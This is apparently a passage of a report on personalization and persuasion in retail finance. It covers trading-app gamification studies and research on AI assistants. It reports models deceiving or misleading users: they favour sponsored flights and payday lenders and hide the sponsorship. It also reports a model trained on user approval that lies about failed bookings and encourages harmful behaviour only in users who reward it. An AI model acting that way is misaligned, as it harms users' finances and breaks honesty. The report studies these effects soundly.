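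One reason for the slow start is that many firms' old computer systems can't yet combine customer data from different products. Firms also worry that a tailored screen might legally count as advice, and many don't trust AI-written text enough to send it unchecked. But many want to personalize more. They told the AFM that personalization could make customers more likely to take "desired follow-up actions", partly by matching the tone of a message to the individual. They also expect more active app use to produce more data, which would make later personalization more effective.

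The AFM encourages firms to use personalization where it helps people make sensible decisions. An app could make it easy for a customer without savings to set up an automatic transfer, and show investments to someone who already has a buffer. Listing products by how well they suit the customer could spare people a long list of unsuitable ones. The AFM's best evidence is a field experiment in which alerting bank customers who were about to overdraw their accounts reduced the overdraft fees they paid. Those fees were income for the bank, so a firm that optimizes for this month's revenue has a reason not to send such alerts. Firms that do send them are betting that financially healthy customers will stay longer.

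The AFM says commercial goals regularly conflict with customers' interests. It wants firms never to put their own interests first, to drop personalization that doesn't serve the customer, and to monitor how customers fare. It also warns of unintended harm. For example, an investment app that keeps highlighting products similar to a customer's earlier purchases could leave her with a poorly diversified portfolio.

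According to the AFM, the effects of tailored screens are often subtle, and people with strong preferences are harder to influence. This is only partly reassuring for investing, because many beginners have no strong preference between two funds. In the invented example, an effect of three percentage points would have been enough to change the firm's recommendation.

### Instructions from the company that deploys the model

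A company that builds an assistant on a language model usually directs it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't normally see. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to a commercial instruction. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The prompt suggested prioritizing those airlines but didn't require it. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

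Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Developers have released newer models since, so these figures are better evidence of how a one-line suggestion can change recommendations than of how any current assistant behaves.

Wu and colleagues also put hints about the customer's job and circumstances into each request. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for well-off customers and fell by 9 for poorer ones, though the fall was within the margin of error. Well-off travelers therefore got worse recommendations more often because of a guess about their income, though someone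 could defend this on the ground that an extra few hundred dollars hurts them less.

Wu and colleagues also fitted the models' choices to a formula much like the one above, a weighted sum of the user's benefit and the company's. They measured the flight's cost to the user relative to her wealth, and the company's gain by its commission. They varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. Most models took the user's wealth into account, but the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. The models generally had a strong tendency to recommend the sponsored flight to begin with, which left some of them little room to respond to a higher commission. So they were probably responding mostly to the suggestion itself rather than working out what would earn the company most.

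Telling a model to put the customer first doesn't reliably stop it from favoring sponsored options. The instruction lowered the rate of sponsored recommendations for many models, though often not to zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the prompt told them to act only in the customer's interest. A provider that adds such an instruction still has to test its effect.

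In another experiment, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when the models mentioned the sponsored one, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the most restrained models in the first experiment, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

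The most worrying result concerns payday loans, which are short-term and expensive. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". That condition gave every model a reason not to mention the lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned them, but all the other models tested recommended them at least 60% of the time.

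Users can defend themselves against some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens, or roughly twenty words, removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except when the products were harmful, such as payday loans. Someone choosing between two flights can ask for a comparison, but someone who urgently needs cash may not know which alternatives to ask about.

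### Advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026, labeled and placed below the response. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads won't influence answers, that it will never sell users' data to advertisers, and that it won't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. It also says it puts user trust ahead of revenue. Ads run on the free tier and the low-cost Go plan, but not on Plus, Pro or business plans, or in accounts that seem to belong to children. OpenAI doesn't allow them near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its examples don't include personal finance, even though much financial advice is regulated by law.

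OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. Users can turn off this personalization or delete their ad data, and free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

At launch, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first. It now uses what its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If a bank bids $5 a click with a score of 0.4, and a fund company bids $3 with a score of 0.8, the fund company wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 a click. This rewards ads that fit the conversation, but relevance is a poor measure of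 benefit to the user, because an ad for a high-fee fund also fits a conversation about funds. OpenAI says the system is meant to maximize "both advertiser and user value", which is close to the weighted sum above, but with no stated value for k.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 31, 2026) reports that most ad campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, or about a dollar a year for each weekly user. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports company goals of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. A hundredfold increase can't come from new users alone, since more than a billion people already use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI would have to show more ads, or charge more for each one by getting better at predicting who will buy.

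Advertising in ChatGPT has expanded quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, OpenAI tells marketers they can reach people in the moments that "shape decisions, and lead to purchase".

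In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. The separation protects those answers, but in a sponsored conversation the user is talking to a system that can respond to her doubts on behalf of a company that wants a sale. Other companies are also moving toward conversational advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a post on Microsoft's advertising blog about "brand agents" and "conversations that convert".

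Few technical barriers keep ads out of an assistant's answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its replies with only about a 2% drop in performance on some benchmarks. Keeping ads and answers separate therefore depends on company policy, which critics doubt will last. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) suggests that payments could bias a model's answers, even on politics. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that commercial incentives could erode the early safeguards and compared the situation to Facebook's history with advertising.

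OpenAI's rival Anthropic has pledged to keep its assistant Claude free of ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads shown separately from the assistant's answers give a company a reason to optimize for how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and OpenAI has explicitly promised not to optimize for time spent. Still, each extra conversation gives OpenAI another place to show an ad, so keeping the promise goes against its short-term interest, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

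### Training on user approval

An assistant can learn to mislead people even when nobody pays for a recommendation. Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and a company could train its model to get more thumbs-up. In the formula above, k would be 0, but approval would replace U.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users gave the assistant poor ratings when it mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.

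In another setting, which resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behavior, such as drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original. This resembles the fund example, where the persuadable half lose money and an inspector sees only good advice.

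Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the assistant trained with the filter stopped lying but learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to catch.

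These results are now two years old and come from small models and simulated users. They show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial assistants behave this way. Later research suggests that milder forms are common. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite findings that models endorse questionable framings far more often than people do, and that users readily follow AI advice but their well-being doesn't improve. They argue that every provider should offer at least one mode optimized for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply.

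Training an assistant on the results of its investment recommendations is hard because those results take so long to appear. A provider could partly address this by training on things it can check immediately, such as whether another fund would have been better in some way and worse in none, given the user's monthly payment. This wouldn't work for decisions that depend on the user's attitude to risk.

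### Reputation, competition and subscriptions

Steering can also cost a provider money. Suppose every customer who discovers she bought the overpriced fund leaves, costing the firm $200 in future profit. The tailored pitch earned only $5 more per customer than the low-fee fund, and 35% of customers bought. If more than about 7% of those buyers found out, the pitch would earn less than the low-fee fund. Wu and colleagues similarly note that chatbots depend on users having a good enough experience to come back.

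Reputation protects people best when bad recommendations are easy to discover. A traveler can find out with one search that they paid double for a flight, but an investor may never notice paying an extra half a percent a year in fund fees. The same firm could therefore have good reason to be honest about flights but not about funds.

So far, ads don't seem to have hurt ChatGPT's reputation much. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. This is reasonable evidence that people tolerate labeled ads below an answer, but weak evidence of how they would react to steering inside one, which they might not notice. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most consumers on its panel would accept ads in return for free access but disliked ads that blur the line between information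 and promotion. Being caught blurring that line would probably hurt OpenAI more than gradually adding more ads.

Competition can make an assistant's recommendations better or worse. Anthropic advertised its ad-free policy during the Super Bowl to attract customers, which puts some pressure on OpenAI to keep its promises. But financial firms told the AFM that customers may switch to a competitor if they don't get a personalized experience. If customers can judge how pleasant an app is but not how good its advice is, competition will mostly make apps more pleasant.

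Subscriptions remove the link between what a user buys and what the provider earns, so they are probably the most direct remedy for paid steering. But a subscription business still needs renewals, which gives it a reason to please people. Subscriptions also protect only those who pay. OpenAI's personal finance feature, for example, is now open to free users in the United States, and the free tier carries ads. Free users probably include many people with little to invest, for whom an extra $300 in fees would matter most.

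## How trading apps turn attention into trades, and what the trades cost

Payment for order flow gives brokers a reason to design apps that get people trading. Researchers can measure how well such designs work because brokers record every order to the second, and because experimenters can build an imitation app and give only some participants a particular feature.

Most of the features that researchers have studied this way, such as lists of popular stocks, points counters and bursts of confetti, look the same to every customer and don't need AI. They are choice architecture rather than personalized persuasion, so the studies are only indirect evidence about AI assistants. But they are the best evidence so far on whether small changes to a screen can alter what people do with their savings.

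### What frequent trading costs

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, examined the accounts of 66,465 households at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The stock market returned 17.9% a year over those years. The average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown in six years to about $26,900 in the market but only $19,100 for the most active traders. Before costs, those traders did about as well as other people. Commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices accounted for the difference.

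Barber and Odean think overconfidence can explain why people kept trading despite such high costs. Bonaparte and Cooper (2010), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, dispute that explanation but not the figures. Their model reproduced the pattern of returns even though every household in it traded rationally. People sell shares for good reasons, such as paying for a house or reducing a tax bill, so a low return after costs doesn't prove that someone traded by mistake.

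Costs per trade have fallen a great deal since the 1990s, but they still add up for someone who trades often. Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking*, studied a broker that sells contracts for difference (CFDs), which let customers bet on a share's price without owning the share. It charged 0.24% per stock trade when the customer closed the position. Suppose an investor with $10,000 pays that rate each time she sells everything she holds and buys something else, and her investments grow by 6% a year before costs. If she replaces her portfolio n times a year, her money grows each year by a factor of

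1.06 × (1 − 0.0024)^n.

| Portfolio replacements per year | Annual return after costs | Balance after 10 years | Balance if she trades 12% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | $17,908 | $17,908 |
| 1 | 5.7% | $17,483 | $17,433 |
| 12 | 3.0% | $13,422 | $12,966 |
| 52 | −6.5% | $5,133 | $4,419 |

At about 24 replacements a year, or one every two weeks, costs use up the whole 6%. The last column shows the effect of an increase in trading typical of the experiments described below, assuming the extra trades are as large as the others. Over ten years, this increase costs an investor who makes one replacement a year $50 and one who makes a replacement every month $456. A feature that makes everyone trade slightly more therefore costs the most to people who already trade a lot.

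Few people trade that fast. *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025) analyzed seven months of records from several of the largest UK trading apps and found that the median user didn't replace any holdings. But 32% of those who traded CFDs replaced their whole portfolio more than once a month on average.

### Popularity lists and limited attention

Someone selling stock usually has only a few holdings to consider, but a buyer has thousands of stocks to choose from and can't study them all. She tends to choose among those that have caught her attention, so a short list on the home screen can greatly narrow the stocks she considers.

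The largest study of this effect concerns Robinhood, the first US broker to offer commission-free trading on a simple phone app. Half of its users were first-time investors. Until August 2020, Robinhood published how many users held each stock. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2020) used 26 months of these counts in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* to find days when users rushed into a stock. For each day, they selected the 0.5% of stocks with the largest percentage increase in holders, which gave about ten buying rushes a day and almost 5,000 in all.

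Over the next 20 trading days, these stocks returned an average of 4.7% less than standard models of the market predict. The shortfall was larger when more buyers rushed in. It was 1.8% over the following month when the number of holders rose by at least 10% in a day, and 19.6% in the 45 cases when the number rose by at least 750%. A crowd of buyers probably pushes the price above what the company is worth, and the price then falls back. In line with this, Barber and colleagues found the effect only in companies worth less than $1 billion, whose prices a crowd of small investors can move.

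Ten stocks accounted for 35% of Robinhood users' net buying, compared with 24% for retail investors in general. The difference could simply reflect who uses the app, since beginners are more easily drawn to whatever is in the news. But Barber and colleagues used two peculiarities of Robinhood's "Top Mover" list to help separate the app's influence from its customers' tastes.

Robinhood's list showed the 20 stocks whose prices had changed most that day, with rises and falls mixed together. Many financial websites list gainers and losers separately and give gainers more prominence. Retail investors elsewhere mostly bought big gainers, while Robinhood users also bought big losers heavily, as expected if they were choosing from the list. The list also left out companies worth less than $300 million. More Robinhood users bought stocks just above that cutoff than stocks just below it with equally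 large price changes. Companies worth $310 million and $290 million should otherwise differ little, so this is strong evidence that the list itself led people to buy.

The list was only one of many influences. Barber and colleagues also looked for buying rushes among retail investors generally, and found 73% of the Robinhood episodes there too. Many Robinhood users were also exchanging tips on Reddit.

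The 4.7% figure is the average shortfall of the stocks Robinhood customers rushed into, measured from the day of the rush, not the customers' overall loss. Most of their money was elsewhere, and as a group they didn't perform reliably worse than standard benchmarks. If a customer had put 5% of her portfolio into one of these stocks, the average shortfall would have cost her about a quarter of 1% of that portfolio. Doing this every week would have cost her much more.

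The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) isolated the effect of a popularity list more cleanly. In its experiment, 2,430 Canadians each received $10,000 in play money to invest in six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks, and earned more real money if their portfolio did well. Participants who saw a list of the most-traded stocks traded no more often than the control group, but were 14% more likely to buy and sell the stocks on the list. The list changed which stocks people traded, an effect that a count of total trades would not show.

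### Notifications and risk-taking

Customers see a list only when they open the app, but a notification can reach them at any time. Arnold and colleagues had records for 243,617 customers of the CFD broker from January 2016 to March 2018. In February 2017, the broker began sending short messages about large price moves and upcoming earnings reports, and it had sent more than 20 million of them by March 2018. In a typical message, it told the customer that a named company's shares were down over 5.2%. The messages contained only public information.

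CFD customers at this broker could choose their leverage, up to ten times their stake. With leverage of two, a 1% fall in the share price costs the customer 2% of her stake. Leverage is a useful measure of risk-taking because a customer sets it separately from her choice of stock. If the messages had only led customers to volatile stocks, the customers' leverage would not necessarily have changed.

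The broker sent each message to only about one or two thousand people, so many others traded the same stock that day without getting one. Arnold and colleagues compared the two groups' leverage before and after the message. They found that trades within 24 hours of a message carried leverage 19 percentage points higher, or about $19 of extra exposure for every $100 staked. The increase was larger among men, younger customers and less experienced customers.

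The main worry about this comparison is that the broker chose the recipients and might have picked people who were about to take more risk anyway. To check this, Arnold and colleagues looked at how recipients traded stocks the message hadn't mentioned, and repeated the analysis with only those who hadn't researched the stock on the broker's website or had never traded it. The effect remained each time.

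Customers clicked on only 8.2% of the messages and traded the stock within a day of receiving only 1.39%. But messages cost almost nothing to send, and 1.39% of 20 million messages is roughly 280,000 trades, although some of those customers would have traded anyway. Half of the trades came within 1.35 hours of the message, which leaves little time for research.

Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, took a more favorable view of Robinhood's price alerts. The app notified customers when a stock they owned or were watching had risen or fallen by 5% since the previous day's close. In the 15 minutes after an alert, retail trades in the stock rose by about 25% relative to trading by professionals, who don't get the alerts. Roughly 1% of the customers who owned the stock traded it within an hour.

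The direction of customers' trades depended on the news, so they weren't just reacting to getting a notification. Sales made up 75% of the extra trades after an alert about a price rise, and purchases made up 83% after an alert about a fall. An investor who wants to sell at a certain price may reasonably prefer an alert to checking her phone all day. Moss also tested whether retail investors' trades became better or worse at predicting the next week's returns, and found no meaningful change overall. This result covers retail investors as a whole, so it can't rule out that inexperienced ones did worse while others did better.

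Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues had earlier tested a much less useful kind of notification for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in *Digital engagement practices* (2024). They gave 9,140 people 50p of real money each to invest in nine invented shares and funds. For five minutes, people could trade or switch to a dull task that paid a penny for each short code they copied correctly. Prices drifted upward but otherwise moved at random, and every trade after the initial purchase carried a 2% fee, so the best plan was to invest once and then copy codes. Even without any special features, people made 13.6 trades on average.

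One group also received a pop-up question every 15 seconds about whether it was time to buy or sell a share whose price had just moved. Past price moves did not predict future ones, so the pop-ups gave no useful information. They still raised the number of trades by 11%. They also raised the proportion of trades in the riskiest products from 36% to about 39.5%, perhaps partly because the pop-ups never included the low-risk funds.

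A notification's effect also depends on what the recipient already believes. In an online experiment reported in *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican found that notices about price trends helped investors with accurate beliefs to learn, but reinforced the mistakes of those with wrong ones. Someone who wrongly thinks a price is due to fall after three rises in a row will treat a notice about those rises as a signal to sell.

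### Points, confetti and lottery-like rewards

Points had the strongest effect in any of these experiments. In the OSC's 2022 experiment, a second group received points for buying or selling stocks. The points were worth at most about eight cents, yet this group made 39% more trades than the control group. Even a trivial immediate reward can make each trade feel like progress, while the cost appears later and elsewhere. Beginners may also infer from the points that a good investor is supposed to trade.

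The OSC's participants paid no fee to trade, which probably inflated the effect. Gathergood and colleagues charged 2% and found a smaller effect. Each purchase gave participants a 70% chance of winning 1,000 points, and more points improved their chance of winning £10 in a draw. With about 10,000 people entered, the draw was worth an expected tenth of a penny to each, yet participants offered the points traded 12% more often.

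Celebratory features such as confetti and badges had a smaller effect. Chapkovski and colleagues found that they raised trading volume by 5.17% on average. Gathergood and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that study, report a 12.5% increase among participants who said they preferred platforms with these features. Those participants generally knew less about finance.

The OSC puts rewards of unpredictable size, timing or likelihood in a separate category called "gamblification", which includes scratch cards and talk of jackpots. Robinhood once gave new members a free share after they scratched off images that looked like a lottery ticket. In 2020, Massachusetts regulators alleged that the company used gamification to encourage constant use of its app. Unpredictable rewards appeal to people's well-known tendency to give small chances too much weight, which can make a one-in-a-thousand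 chance of $10 seem more attractive than a certain cent.

The same bias makes some investments attractive. A cheap option that will probably expire worthless but might pay twenty times its price appeals in much the same way as a scratch card, and so does a highly leveraged CFD. On the UK apps, customers opened two fifths of their CFD positions with leverage of 20 to 1. At that level, a 5% move against the customer can wipe out the whole stake.

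It is much less certain that a prize draw makes people want riskier investments. In the UK experiment, it raised the share of trades in the riskiest products by two percentage points, even though buying a safe fund earned the same points. But participants' portfolios were no riskier at the end, so they may just have bought and sold those products more often. The experiment also combined points with a lottery, so it can't separate their effects.

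Badges can also encourage caution. AMF (2023), a study for the French markets regulator, warns that gamification attracts young and poorly informed investors to trading apps, but also cites research in which gamification improved financial literacy and encouraged saving. In its own experiment, as Gathergood and colleagues summarize it, badges for holding a risky portfolio made people take more risk, and badges for holding a safe one made them take less. The OSC took up the idea of beneficial designs in a 2026 study. If designers can use points to get people to trade more, they could presumably also use them to get people to diversify.

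### Social feeds, copying and leaderboards

Beginners often look to other investors when they don't know what to buy. That can be sensible if the others know more, but most people in an app's feed are probably beginners too. When they follow one another into the same stock, they are herding, and the Robinhood data give some evidence of what tends to happen next.

The OSC's *Gamification Revisited* (2024) recruited 3,509 Canadians for another simulation with play money. Participants could trade six stocks based on the real prices of very small technology companies. Each week the researchers promoted certain stocks and varied how participants heard about them. One group saw a feed of invented posts, such as one saying a stock had "potential for BIG gains". Another saw the exact trades of a supposedly successful investor, with brief comments. A third saw a table of how many people had bought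 and sold each stock.

Participants with the social feed placed 12% more of their trading volume in the promoted stocks than the control group did. Those who could copy the successful investor placed 18% more. The table of numbers had no effect. The OSC thinks the effects differed because the displays required different amounts of thought, and copying a trade is easier than interpreting a table. That explanation fits the results, but the displays also differed in other ways. For example, a post expresses enthusiasm, while the table was deliberately neutral.

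Neither the feed nor the copying feature increased the number of trades. As with the list of popular stocks in 2022, people shifted their trades between stocks. The experiment may understate the effect of copy trading, because participants had to enter each trade by hand, whereas real platforms can copy several investors automatically. It may overstate the effect of the feed, because participants knew almost nothing else about the invented stocks. Comments probably influenced them more than they would in a real app with charts and news.

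Game-like features don't always increase trading. In the OSC's experiment, people who saw a leaderboard made 14% fewer trades, although the OSC had expected them to trade more in order to climb the ranking. People near the top and bottom traded less, while those in the middle traded more. Perhaps leaders wanted to protect their position and stragglers gave up. In the UK experiment, a leaderboard didn't significantly change the average number of trades, but people who saw one bought 6% more shares.

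### From more trading to worse outcomes

The experimenters assigned features at random, so they can be confident that the features caused the changes in trading. To conclude that customers end up worse off, they would also have to show that the extra trades cost money, that customers don't earn it back, and that customers don't enjoy the trading enough to think it worth the price.

In the UK experiment, none of the four features significantly reduced returns, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a loss of the size expected. Each additional trade reduced a participant's return by about 0.1 percentage points, so the 1.5 extra trades from notifications should have lowered returns by about 0.15 points. Returns varied far more than that, with an average of 22.3% and a standard deviation of nearly 29 points. With about 1,800 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect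 a difference of less than roughly two points, which is more than ten times the expected loss.

Participants did lose money in another way, because all four features drew them away from the paid task of copying codes. Even a display of flashing red and green prices, which didn't increase trading, had this effect. Participants copied between 1.1 and 3.8 fewer codes, down from an average of 15.1. At a penny per code, even the smallest drop cost them about ten times what the prize draw was worth. None of the features led people to look more often at the products' risk scores and past performance, and those who saw flashing prices looked less often.

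The best recent evidence on real losses over longer periods is the UK account study from 2025. Gathergood and colleagues obtained records from three periods between November 2021 and November 2022, covering 176,159 investors whose portfolios had exceeded £100. They matched 63% of their full sample to credit files, which let them compare losses with income. They also counted each app's engagement features, such as leaderboards, frequent notifications and preset investment amounts, and grouped the apps by whether they had at most one, two to four, or five or more.

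The median user of a trading app with many features made seven times as many trades as the median user of an app with few. About 10% of users of the feature-heavy apps had a large loss, which the researchers define as realized losses above 2% of a user's income for the period (about £426 for someone with the median income). On the apps with few features, 7% had a large loss. Adjusting for age, gender and how long people had held their accounts widened the gap to 4.8 percentage points.

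These differences could come from the products the apps sold. Only apps with many features sold CFDs and cryptocurrencies, and crypto prices fell sharply during the study. When the researchers also adjusted for whether a customer had used these products, the gap in large losses shrank to 0.8 points, and the differences in returns were no longer statistically significant. Customers of apps in the middle group had fewer large losses than customers of apps with the fewest features. This is some evidence against a simple theory that more features mean more harm, although the middle group's customers also had small portfolios.

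Adjusting for the products could hide some of the harm, though. If notifications and leaderboards lead people into CFDs, these features contribute to the losses on those CFDs, and the adjustment removes that contribution. Gathergood and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as proof of cause in either direction.

A trading-app company could determine whether a feature hurts customers' returns by turning it off for a random group of them and tracking their returns for a year or two. The researchers asked the firms for any such tests of how the features affected customers, but none had run one as of the end of December 2022. Companies that routinely test which message sells best could also test whether their features hurt customers, so they are partly choosing not to find out.

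Harm may also be concentrated in a small group of investors, which averages would hide. Gathergood and colleagues drew on problem gambling research to build an index of worrying behavior, such as trading at night, making frequent deposits or investing while badly behind on debts. Only 0.35% of investors met five or more of the eight criteria. They were 64 percentage points more likely to suffer a large loss than investors who met none, and adjusting for CFDs and crypto made little difference. The app's features may not have caused their behavior, but a company that could detect it would have reason to stop sending them alerts.

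### The case for the apps

Trading apps have made investing cheaper and easier than it was a few decades ago, when retail investors placed orders by phone and paid heavy commissions. Barber and colleagues cite research showing that even small costs can keep less wealthy households out of the stock market. In the first four months of 2021, UK customers opened more than a million accounts with four trading apps, nearly double the number opened at all other retail investment platforms combined. Someone who would otherwise have left her savings in cash may gain more from owning shares than she loses by trading them too often. The average household in Barber and Odean's study replaced three quarters of its portfolio each year and still earned 16.4% annually, though in a good period for shares.

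That benefit depends on what the customers would have done instead and what they buy. Gathergood and colleagues note that some users of flashy trading apps might otherwise gamble online, where they would lose money faster. Others might use a plain app with index funds. A broker could also offer low commissions without confetti. The apps' defenders can reply that such features help attract people who would never have opened a plain app. Gathergood and colleagues consider this possible, but their 2024 experiment didn't test it.

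A second defense of gamified apps is that they attract people who are already eager to trade. Chapkovski and colleagues tested this by comparing people who chose a platform with people who were assigned one. They attribute 70% of the difference in trading between gamified and plain platforms to differences between the people who chose each kind, and 30% to the features. Comparisons between brokers can therefore greatly overstate the effect of an app's features. In early 2020, Robinhood users traded nine times as many shares per dollar in their accounts as E-Trade customers did, but much of that gap would probably have existed even if both companies had used the same app.

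Self-selection weakens the claim that the features create traders, but the features may still do harm. If people who know less about finance prefer apps with badges and confetti, and also respond more strongly to them, the features reach the people most likely to be hurt. As the table of trading costs above shows, an extra 12% of trades costs an active trader far more than an occasional one.

The experiments also used tiny stakes. A participant in the OSC's 2024 study could earn at most $1.10 by investing well, and someone with so little to lose might trade to pass the time. People would presumably be more careful with their own savings. On the other hand, real apps combine many features and use them for years, while each experimental group saw only one for a few minutes. The records from Robinhood and the CFD broker suggest that lists and notifications still affect trading when real money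 is at stake. The evidence on points comes only from simulations, so the 39% figure in particular is a poor guide to behavior in a real account.

### What carries over to AI assistants

The features in these studies used little or no personal information. Robinhood's alerts depended on which stocks a customer owned, and the CFD broker chose who received each message, but the wording was standard, with no arguments tailored to individuals. The studies therefore can't show how well an assistant would persuade people by discussing their debts or their children, and the percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to conversations with an assistant.

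Being on the list probably matters with AI assistants too. An assistant that names three funds when asked what to buy narrows the field much as Robinhood's list did, and more severely. The $300 million cutoff shows that people can buy a stock because it appeared on the list, without anyone recommending it. An audit that checks only for false or pushy statements would miss this kind of steering, so it should also record which products an assistant mentions and which it leaves out.

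Timing also matters in both settings. Customers of the CFD broker who responded to a message mostly did so within a couple of hours and took somewhat more risk than usual. An assistant linked to a bank account could time its messages much more precisely, for example by sending them just after payday. Unlike a notification, it could also explain the fees or ask the customer why she wants to trade.

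The subgroup results give the clearest reason to worry about personalization. In the UK experiment, a leaderboard had no significant effect on the average number of trades, but it made people with low financial literacy trade more. Notifications and points increased trading more among women than among men. Every feature except flashing prices led investors under 35 to hold riskier portfolios, although there was no such effect in the sample as a whole. A system that learned from customers' reactions could increase trading without changing the features, by showing each one mainly to the people who responded to it most.

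None of these experiments let a system choose its targets in this way. The OSC expects that a message such as "80% of investors like you are buying ACME" would work at least as well as a general list of popular stocks, because it would seem more relevant. This is a reasonable guess, but the table of other people's trades in the OSC's 2024 experiment had no effect.

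## What happens when an AI adviser is told to promote a product

Wu and colleagues showed that language models often favor a sponsored product when their instructions hint that they should. The study tested models rather than customers, so it doesn't show whether people would follow the recommendation. The trading-app studies don't show this either, because a list of popular stocks can't respond to a customer's doubts as a chatbot can. In three other experiments, people talked to a chatbot that researchers had instructed to promote something. In one of them, the researchers could tell for certain who ended up with the wrong product.

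### A choice with a right answer

Greubel and colleagues based their experiment on two funds that track the same index, using the earlier rule of subtracting the purchase charge from the payment and then taking off the final percentage. In this example, Fund A charges $1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while Fund B charges $4 and 1%. The table leaves out index growth, which is the same for both funds.

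| Monthly payment | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 49 × 0.96 = 47.04 | 46 × 0.99 = 45.54 | A |
| $100 | 99 × 0.96 = 95.04 | 96 × 0.99 = 95.04 | Tie |
| $200 | 199 × 0.96 = 191.04 | 196 × 0.99 = 194.04 | B |

A is better for anyone who pays in less than $100 a month, and B is better for anyone who pays in more, because B's $4 charge is 8% of a $50 payment but only 2% of a $200 one.

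For the $50 saver, B is a dominated option. She could almost work this out in her head by turning the purchase charge into a percentage of the payment and adding the final charge. At $50 a month, A comes to 2% + 4% = 6% and B to 8% + 1% = 9%. At $200, A comes to 4.5% and B to 3%. This shortcut fails for some pairs of funds, but it works for this pair and for the pair in the experiment.

### The chatbot's effect on investors

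In April and May 2026, Greubel and colleagues recruited investors online and gave each of them 100 units of an experimental currency in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. Each investor first chose how many units to put into an index fund every period, then saw the fees of the two funds on offer. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% at the end. The first was better for anyone investing 66 units or less per period, and the second was better for everyone else. Because investors had already chosen their amounts, the experimenters knew which fund was better for each of them before any advice began.

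Three hundred investors chose a fund on their own, and another 600 had to send at least one message to an AI adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The experimenters gave the chatbot the amount being invested and both funds' charges, and told it to promote one fund, picked at random. They gave it no arguments or sales tactics, and they didn't tell investors about the instruction. When they separately asked the same model to find the better fund for 1,000 random amounts, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad recommendations came from the instruction rather than from trouble with the arithmetic.

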